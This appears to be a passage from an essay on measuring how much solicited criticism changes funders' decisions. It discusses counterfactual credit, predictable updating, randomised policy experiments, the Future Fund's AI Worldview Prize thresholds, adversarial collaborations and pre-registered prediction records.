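| Doubtful insiders chose the critic | 15% | 15% | 3.3 |
| The critique justified an earlier decision | 15% | 25% | 2 |

The note almost rules out the explanations in which the critique played no part in the funder's deliberations. It is much weaker evidence against the other two, that the director had doubts or had a decision to defend, because a director in either position would also want a critique on file. An earlier draft of the decision would be more useful for ruling out either explanation than a second note of the same kind.

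Internal notes are visible only to the funder's staff and board, and to outside reviewers with unusual access, such as METR had at Anthropic. Everyone else depends on what the funder releases. A funder that publishes a note only when it makes the exercise look good can raise outsiders' estimates from 44% to 79%.

An outsider who hasn't seen a note should keep the estimate at 44%. An insider who has searched the files and found no note should lower it to 30%, where it stood before the other three clues were considered. On the figures above, the probability of finding no note is 50% if the critique was decisive and 90% if it wasn't, a ratio of 0.56.

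### Changes that come early

Criticism often speeds up a change that would have come later anyway. If the invented funder would have made the same shift of $5 million a year without the critic, but two years later, the critic's effect is two years of that money, or $10 million. Someone who treated the change as permanent and counted ten years of it would report $50 million.

The calculation has to allow for doubt about whether the critique was decisive. If the probability that it was decisive is 79%, the expected effect is $7.9 million, and if it is 44%, the expected effect is $4.4 million. There may also be some chance that the change would never have come without the critique. Suppose the critique was certainly decisive, and that without it there was a 75% chance that the funder would have made the change two years later and a 25% chance that it would not have done so within ten years.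 The expected effect is then 0.75 × $10 million plus 0.25 × $50 million, or $20 million, of which $12.5 million comes from the less likely case.

Estimating how much later the change would have come without the critique requires separate evidence. The funder may have scheduled a strategy review for the following year, at which it would probably have noticed the problem. If the similar funder that acted without the critique made the change 18 months after the first funder, the critique may have brought the first funder's decision forward by about that much.

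A share of the credit can leave unclear whether criticism made a change more likely or only made it happen sooner. When GiveWell gave its red team 70% of the credit for declining a grant, the figure could have meant a 70% chance that GiveWell would otherwise have made the grant. For a change that continues from year to year, 70% could instead mean that the criticism supplied 70% of the reasons for something that was bound to happen within months. Counting 70% of the money would then greatly exaggerate the effect. An observer therefore also needs to estimate when the change would have happened without the criticism.

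Funding work two years earlier can be worth more than the sum implies if the opportunity would have disappeared in the meantime, but it can be worth nothing if another donor was about to fund the same work.

### Updates that were already due

The last critic to speak before an organisation changes its mind may get credit for a change that was overdue. Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (May 2023) why someone who expects to be persuaded later often has reason to change their mind now.

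Carlsmith shows that a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next change of mind. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, should expect to become more confident. But the 1% chance of falling from 99% to zero exactly balances the 99% chance of rising one point. The average of a person's possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, should equal their present estimate.

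Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that one of its research agendas is a dead end. It also expects a 60% chance of disappointing results next year, which would raise its estimate to 50%, and a 40% chance of good results, which would lower it to 10%. The weighted average of those two estimates is 34%, so by its own reasoning the funder's current estimate should be 34%, not 20%. If the results disappoint and a critic then persuades the funder to raise its estimate to 50%, the funder should already have made 14 points of that 30-point increase before it saw the results or the criticism.

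Carlsmith applied this reasoning to the 5% estimate in his report on power-seeking AI. He had given a 65% chance that people would build the relevant systems, so his estimate implied about 92% confidence that things would turn out all right if they did. Fairly soon after releasing the report, he decided that this was too optimistic, because he expected to be much more frightened when facing machines that surpassed humans in science and strategy. This helps explain why his estimate later rose above 10%. He credits reflection, not the reviewers, although a reviewer's comment could have prompted the reflection.

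The same principle limits how often large changes of mind should happen. If a funder gives a claim a 5% chance, it should think there is at most a 10% chance that its estimate will ever reach 50%. A higher chance would by itself bring the average of its future estimates above 5%. One such jump may be bad luck, but a funder that makes jumps of this size on four out of ten such claims has probably been slow to take in evidence, and whoever was arguing with it at the time deserves less of the credit.

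There are exceptions. Carlsmith mentions people who are afraid of flying and know that a crash will feel more likely once they are on the plane. They have no reason to raise their estimate of the risk beforehand, because they don't trust the estimate they will make on board. A funder that expects to give in to persistent critics, without expecting them to be right, is in the same position.

Some estimates should also rise predictably for a while. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a boater thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to be fatal. The risk of death is 8%, and will probably rise to 10% when the boater sees no sign marking the river as safe. That rise isn't evidence of lag, but a jump to 50% at the same point would need another explanation.

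A late update can still be valuable, because the critic who finally gets a slow organisation to act has shortened the delay. In the speed-up calculation, that critic gets credit for the time saved. But the size of the update is a poor measure of how strong the last argument was.

### Experiments with officials

Researchers can measure what would have happened anyway much more directly when they choose at random who receives the evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session about research on tax reminder letters, a cheap policy that had worked in several trials. About 38% of the invited mayors came, compared with fewer than 1% of the 937 in the control group.

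Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not. Comparing mayors who came with those who stayed away would have been misleading, because the ones who came were younger and better educated. They attributed the difference between the invited and uninvited groups to the invited mayors who attended. The result implies that an invitation by itself raised the use of reminders by about 4 points.

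If the mayors who attended the session would otherwise have acted like the control group, about 42% of their municipalities used reminders afterwards, and a quarter of those did so because of the session. Crediting the session with all of them would exaggerate its effect fourfold. A funder risks the same mistake if it measures the influence of its critics by counting how many of their recommendations it now follows.

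The session might have worked even without any research in it, because some mayors may just have learned that reminders were an option. But it had no detectable effect on the use of financial incentives for paying taxes, so it probably did more than draw attention to unpaid taxes. Officials in the treatment group also guessed closer to the research figure for how well reminders work than officials in the control group did, and this was true even of tax staff who had not attended.

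Hjort and colleagues studied beliefs more closely in a separate experiment with 764 officials from 579 municipalities. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and the researchers randomly chose which of several studies to offer them. On average, officials who saw a result moved their estimate roughly a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter did not change their estimate. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the extra weight was apparently less than the difference in size justified.

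Neither experiment involved criticism of the officials' own work, which people may resist more strongly. Reminder letters are also cheap and uncontroversial, whereas accepting criticism of a research agenda may mean abandoning years of effort.

A study of American cities comes closer to solicited criticism, because the cities had helped to design the tests. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Each trial tested new wording or a new message, such as a simpler letter about unpaid fines. The cities later used the tested version in only 20 cases (27%).

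The trial results made little difference to which messages were adopted. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had a statistically significant benefit, and 25% of those that had no benefit or made things worse. Adoption was only 1.2 times as likely after a clear success as after a failure, so it is weak evidence that the result persuaded anyone.

Adoption depended far more on whether the city had already been sending a similar message. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of the 21 cases where they had (67%), but in only 6 of the 52 cases where the trial had introduced a new message (12%). The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. It was 55 percentage points, while researchers, officials and others who forecast the results had expected 11.

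DellaVigna and colleagues mainly blame organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for sending it, so somebody only has to change the words. With a new letter, someone has to set up the routine again after the trial ends. The cities did not choose at random which trials would use existing letters, so some hidden difference could explain part of the gap. Forgetting the results doesn't seem to be the explanation, since staff remembered the findings correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they mentioned them.

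If funders behave in the same way, a critic who corrects a number in an existing model is much more likely to see a change than one who proposes a new programme, even when the second critic is more persuasive. When a funder does set up something new and difficult soon after a critique, that is stronger evidence that the critique had an effect, because inertia makes the funder less likely to have done it anyway.

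### What a funder could randomise

A funder with many similar grants could choose at random which ones to send to a critic before deciding on renewal. The difference in outcomes between the reviewed and unreviewed grants would estimate the effect of the reviews, including changes the funder would otherwise have made later. If leaving some grants unreviewed seemed unfair, the funder could commission reviews of all of them and delay a random half until after the decision.

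An experiment comparing grants with and without a critique would need more grants than most funders have. Suppose a funder substantially changes 20% of its grants at renewal without a critique and 40% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the funder would need about 80 grants in each group. GiveWell made 55 grants in 2024, so it would need nearly three years of grants.

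Randomising within a committee would produce data faster. Half the members could read a critique before voting on how to divide a budget, while the other half read a neutral summary of the same length. The summary matters because rereading a file for any reason can change someone's vote. Members would have to vote before they talked to one another, or the critique would influence both groups and the experiment would understate its effect. Information spread this way in Brazil, from the mayors to their tax officials.

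These experiments suit repeated decisions about money. A research group has only one agenda at a time, so it cannot send half to a critic and leave the other half as a comparison. But it could randomise smaller choices, such as which planned experiments outsiders review before work begins.

Comparing a handful of organisations is a weak way to tell whether a change would have happened anyway. Suppose three of six funders ask for criticism, and three of the six later change their priorities. If criticism has no effect and chance determines which funders ask for it, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three funders that changed had asked for criticism, and a 1 in 2 chance that at least two had. A perfect match would therefore be only moderately strong evidence that criticism mattered, and a two-to-one split would be almost no evidence.

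Real funders choose whether to ask for criticism, and those that do may already doubt their plans or be unusually willing to revise them. They would then have changed their plans more often than other funders even without the criticism. Funders also read the same papers and hire from the same small field, so six funders may provide much less evidence than six independent cases would.

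## Predictions recorded before the criticism is read

Most funders make too few similar grants to test the effects of criticism by experiment, but any funder can record a prediction. A recorded prediction is a dated statement of what the criticism might change and by how much, written before anyone in the organisation reads the criticism.

A prediction written before the criticism is read records the starting view, which people otherwise tend to remember as closer to their present one. It also names the decisions at stake, so nobody can later search 20 budget categories for one that happened to shrink. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026) recommends that scientists register their hypotheses before an experiment for similar reasons. A written hypothesis counters hindsight and forgetting, and it lets others see whether an explanation survived the test or needed changes afterwards.

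The most useful prediction to record may be the chance that the change would happen without any criticism. If a funder writes in March that it has a 90% chance of ending a grant regardless of the review, and ends it in July after a harsh one, the reviewer deserves little credit. If the funder had written 10%, the same decision would be strong evidence that the review mattered, unless other news arrived in between.

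### What organisations have committed to

Organisations that ask for criticism often publish their starting view. Judging by their published terms, they seldom state how much that view would have to change to count, or which decision the change would affect.

| Exercise | Starting view | Change that would count | Decision named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Carlsmith's report, 2021 | His 5% estimate | None | None |
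| Contest on effective altruism, 2022 | None, since it covered a whole movement | A marked rise or fall in a judge's confidence | None |
| GiveWell's contest, 2022 | Its cost-effectiveness models | No figure, though programmes had to clear a funding bar | Dividing money among programmes it already supported |
| Future Fund prize, 2022 | Three probabilities | Numerical thresholds | None |
| Open Philanthropy's contest, 2023 | The range of the judges' estimates | None | None |
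| *AI 2027* bounty | Published forecasts | Enough to make the scenario substantially different | None |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic's draft reports | None | None |

GiveWell's dollar forecast for its red team is not in the table because GiveWell made it after the findings. Only the Future Fund gave numbers for the change it was looking for.

### The Future Fund's prize

The Future Fund gave away money from the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (September 23, 2022), Beckstead, leopold and colleagues offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed the fund's basic assumptions about AI. They strongly suspected that the fund was too worried about AI, not worried enough, or focused on the wrong part of the problem. Finding out which would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

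Entrants had three months to move one of three probabilities past a threshold. The table adds what each threshold meant in odds.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | For $500,000 | Change in odds | For $1.5 million | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control of it causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | 2.3 times lower or 3.1 times higher | Below 3% or above 75% | 5.7 times lower or 17 times higher |
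| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 2.3 times lower or 3.3 times higher | Below 3% or above 75% | 8.1 times lower or 12 times higher |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | 3.5 times lower | Not offered | |

The terms favoured sceptics. To earn the same money on the first claim, someone arguing that the risk was negligible needed evidence strong enough to divide the fund's odds by about 6, while someone arguing that disaster was likely had to multiply them by 17.

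A $500,000 award would have been good evidence of a changed belief, because the fund did not have to make one. The smaller prizes would have been much weaker evidence. The fund promised at least six awards of $15,000 or $50,000 whether or not its estimates changed, and it offered $200,000 for an analysis or critique good enough to become the standard reference.

Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. The fund therefore planned a second panel, of superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment, to look for entries that deserved a prize but had not received one. If the panel found that the fund had wrongly refused an entry one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, for at most one entry per claim. If an essay had changed the panel's views a lot but not the fund's, readers would have had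 reason to suspect the fund of stubbornness. However, the panel would have read only a selection of popular or nominated entries, and the fund did not promise to read every entry either. One commenter pointed out that half the winners of another recent contest had attracted almost no attention from other readers.

According to the announcement's footnotes, the probabilities were betting odds that the fund would consider fair. They were Nick Beckstead's, who ran the fund, and did not necessarily represent the views of his team or its donors. A commenter asked whether Beckstead controlled all the money, since otherwise entrants should try to persuade the other managers too. According to another footnote, the prize might encourage people to hold views different from the fund's, but this seemed hard to avoid because the fund wanted information that would change its decisions. A slight improvement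 on an existing standard reference would not automatically win, according to the last footnote.

The fund answered "We don't know" when asked what could substantially change its views. It listed some preferences, such as explicit probabilities and clearly stated premises, and thought a group of technical experts could persuade it by reaching quite different conclusions and explaining why. For comparison, Beckstead told entrants that the reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful to varying degrees, but that none would have won a large prize. Several commenters still felt they were guessing, and wanted to know the fund's cruxes, the beliefs its conclusions depended on, before they spent weeks on an essay.

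The fund never awarded a prize. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that payment now seemed very unlikely. Open Philanthropy (2022) promised a replacement contest with less prize money, different judges and different winning criteria. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, the highest-scoring essays won regardless of how much they had changed the judges' beliefs, so the new contest lacked the main advantage of the thresholds.

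### Why thresholds were not enough

The Future Fund defined its thresholds by beliefs and did not name any grants. Lowering a risk estimate from 15% to 7% roughly halves the expected loss, but a funder that thought its work was worth ten times the cost would still want to fund it. An observer who learned that the estimate had reached 7% would not have known which grants to check.

Other beliefs could affect the budget just as much. One commenter noted that cutting the risk from 15% to 1.5% would change the value of AI safety work about as much as a tenfold rise in the estimated cost of solving the problem, and guessed that the fund's view of the cost would be much easier to change. None of the thresholds covered that cost. Beckstead replied to such complaints that the fund had wanted to start with something it could judge fairly cleanly.

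Thresholds also reward critics unevenly. If one essay raises an estimate from 20% to 30% and a second raises it from 30% to 45%, only the second crosses the threshold, although both raise the odds by a similar proportion. The fund reserved the right to share a prize in such cases. A commenter proposed paying for each bit of evidence instead, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

Another commenter replied that small updates are worth much less than that scheme implies. Suppose a funder thinks early and late AGI are equally likely and divides its money equally between preparing for each. If its estimate changes by one percentage point, it moves 1% of its money, and each dollar moved does only slightly more good than before. If its estimate changes by ten points, it moves ten times as much money, and the extra good per dollar is also about ten times as large, so the larger update is worth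 roughly 100 times the smaller one. This is a reason to offer disproportionately large prizes for large changes, as the fund did.

The most serious gap is that events alone can push an estimate across a threshold. Beckstead put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, so his odds had to rise by a factor of 3.3 to pass 45%. Without news, they should have fallen. He spread the probability of AGI over the years to 2100, with about twice as much per year at the beginning as at the end, which implies about a 4% chance of AGI by December 2026. Without AGI by then, his 20% for 2043 would have dropped to about 16%.

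Other forecasters moved sharply the other way. Between July 2022 and April 2026, Lifland's median date for AGI moved from several years after 2043 to about a decade before it. Those medians don't determine his probability of AGI by 2043, but if it rose from 40% to 70%, his odds grew by a factor of 3.5. Multiplying Beckstead's odds by the same factor would have raised his probability from 20% to 47%, just past the threshold. If Lifland's probability rose only to 65%, the same calculation would have brought Beckstead's to 41%, and the fund would have owed nothing.

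Events alone could therefore have raised the estimate above 45% by 2026, though this is far from certain. Events may not explain all of Lifland's change, and the superforecasters who answered Open Philanthropy's questionnaire in 2023 thought AGI would probably not arrive even by 2070. Definitions of AGI also vary. The Future Fund's required AI that could replace human labour for $25 an hour or less.

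The three-month deadline reduced the problem but did not remove it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, when the contest would still have been open. If the fund had survived and raised its estimate that winter, it would have needed a way to tell how much of the rise came from the essays.

### Adversarial collaboration

Some scientists have committed themselves to more detailed predictions through adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and state what each side expects before seeing the data. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). The method seemed to suit research on consciousness, where a survey of more than 400 experiments had found that an experiment's design alone largely predicted which theory it would support.

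The Cogitate Consortium used the method to test two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, set out which results would support, challenge or refute each theory. They also identified which failed predictions would be less conclusive because the measurements might be at fault.

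*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in Nature two years later. Teams with no stake in either theory showed pictures to 256 people and recorded their brain activity. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, but the teams found only brief synchrony. Each theory also made some correct predictions.

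Neither side gave up its theory. Kahneman had warned the organisers to expect this, joking that when adversaries face an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points". Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, suggested that limited sampling could explain the missing synchrony, as only 12 electrodes were in the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Stanislas Dehaene, the main architect of workspace theory, suspected that participants' minds had wandered before the pictures vanished.

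Because the protocol was public, outsiders can judge these explanations. Dehaene's explanation has some basis, since the protocol predicted a second burst only if people consciously noticed the picture disappear. But participants only had to press a button for certain target pictures, so their responses don't show whether they noticed the disappearance. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* (2025) argues that researchers should register such background assumptions along with their predictions, because the meaning of a failed prediction depends on them. A funder could likewise list in advance the reasons it would accept for discounting a critique.

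Ferrante and colleagues gave both sides space to respond and let readers judge. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times (2025) that the best one can hope for from such a project is that other people change their minds. Hakwan Lau, a critic of the study, saw no sign that the results had affected the theories.

Other collaborations have ended similarly. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 participants from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their adversary had not changed their views enough. All 29 came from projects that had reached or nearly reached publication, so the survey did not include people whose collaborations had broken down. The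 findings suggest that a recorded prediction may help a funder's board and donors judge a critique, even if it does little to change the views of the staff who made the prediction.

People who agree on predictions can still disagree about how much each result should count. A newer consciousness project plans to combine its results using a Bayesian method chosen beforehand, according to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026). A funder could similarly write down, in advance, a likelihood ratio for each finding a reviewer might report.

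### Forecasting the findings

Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in Science in 2019 that researchers routinely collect forecasts of a study's results before releasing the results. People who read a finished study often feel they would have guessed the answer, and the forecasts show whether they would have. In the study of American cities, for example, forecasters greatly underestimated how much it mattered whether a city already sent a similar letter.

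Before opening a critique, a funder could ask its staff to list the objections they expect. Any point nobody listed is more likely to be new to them. GiveWell's staff read the AI models' criticisms before deciding which of the useful ones were new, and by then familiar and unfamiliar points are harder to tell apart.

The Unjournal is a nonprofit that pays experts to evaluate research publicly. In its Pivotal Questions project, it first asks funders and charities which uncertainties matter most to their decisions, and turns these into questions precise enough to forecast. It then commissions experts to evaluate the relevant research and asks how the estimates should change.

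A funder can also choose questions by scoring how far it expects each answer to move a forecast, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its worried and sceptical groups. It should also check whether the movement could change its decision. Suppose it sees a 40% chance that a research approach will fail, and would stop funding it at 70%. One review has an even chance of raising the estimate to 60% or lowering it to 20%, an average movement of 20 points. Another has a 10% chance of raising it to 76% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 36%, an average of about 7 points. The funder would probably learn more from the first review, but only the second could lead it to stop funding the approach.

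### A one-page record

The invented record below combines these ideas. A funder has hired a reviewer to criticise its support for interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and author | March 1, before the review arrives. The programme head, who sets the budget |
| Current estimate | 40% that by the end of 2029 interpretability tools will find planted faults in large models better than simpler methods do. Two colleagues, asked separately, answered 30% and 55% |
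| Decision at stake | Next year's spending on interpretability, now $6 million |
| Threshold for action | Below 25%, cut to $3 million. Above 60%, raise to $9 million |
| Change expected with no criticism | Test results due in May are equally likely to be good or bad. Bad results would lower the estimate to 30%, and other news would then bring a 30% chance of the cut. Good results would raise it to 50%, with a 20% chance of the increase |
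| Objections already known | Researchers have tested the tools mainly on small models |
| Acceptable reason to discount the review | The reviewer examined an outdated version of the tools |
| Review date | July 15, and again a year later. If data are late, the programme head gives an estimate anyway |
| Outside assessor | A researcher who has no grant from the funder and did not choose the reviewer. Keeps a copy of the record and decides the credit share |
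| Unforeseen points | Blank until the programme head has read the review |

Now suppose that the May test results are bad and the review is harsh. By July the estimate is 22%, and the funder cuts the budget from $6 million to $3 million. After the bad results there was already a 30% chance of the cut, so the expected budget without the review was 0.7 × $6 million plus 0.3 × $3 million, or $5.1 million. The review's estimated effect is therefore $2.1 million, not the full $3 million reduction. The review also accounts for about half of the change in belief, since the test results divided the odds by 1.6 and the review divided them by a further 1.5.

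The calculation's accuracy depends on the forecast of what would have happened without the review. A funder can test its forecasting by making the same kind of forecast for grants that no critic examines, then checking how often those grants change. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar check on 198 forecasts with known outcomes. Events that staff had given a 10 to 20% chance (17% on average) happened 25% of the time. A funder with that record should treat a 15% forecast as slightly more than 20%.

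GiveWell's experience also shows why the instruction about late data is needed. In January 2022 its staff gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, they would estimate the chlorine dispensers to be at least 6 to 8 times as cost-effective as cash. By then they had too little new data and had not updated the estimate. The review that updated it came more than two years later.

### Objections to recording predictions

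A list of expected changes could direct attention away from the best criticism, which may be something nobody foresaw. Commenters on the Future Fund's prize worried that the strongest arguments were out of scope, including arguments that the fund should work on a different part of the AI problem. A record organised around decisions reduces this risk, because even an argument the funder didn't anticipate can affect a budget. The list of known objections also helps show that a surprising argument was new. But if a critic persuades a funder that it has divided its work into the wrong categories, the old thresholds may no longer mean anything. The assessor then has to rely on ordinary evidence, such as dated drafts and notes.

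Numerical targets also encourage gaming. A commenter observed that an entrant with evidence on both sides had a reason to present only the evidence that would move the fund towards a threshold. The fund had an incentive too, since stopping at 44% instead of 45% would have saved it $500,000. Paying critics a flat fee removes both incentives but gives up the attraction of a large prize. A funder could instead publish the decisions at stake and leave the exact thresholds with the outside assessor until the review date, so that critics know what matters but have no number to aim at.

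Finally, people who have announced a position may feel they have to defend it. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, students who had written down their own judgements were less likely to give in to a group that contradicted them. This helped the students because the group was wrong, but it would hurt a funder that resisted sound criticism for the same reason. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* argues that a field can benefit when individual scientists stick to their theories, because nobody yet knows which approach is right, but this is less reassuring when one funder supplies much of the field's money.

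A funder can reduce the pressure by keeping its estimate private until the review date and having someone other than the estimate's author make the final decision. Stating a threshold for action can also create pressure to change. A programme head who set the threshold at 25% in March and estimates 22% in July has to make the cut or explain to the assessor why not. No known study has tested which pressure is stronger among funders.
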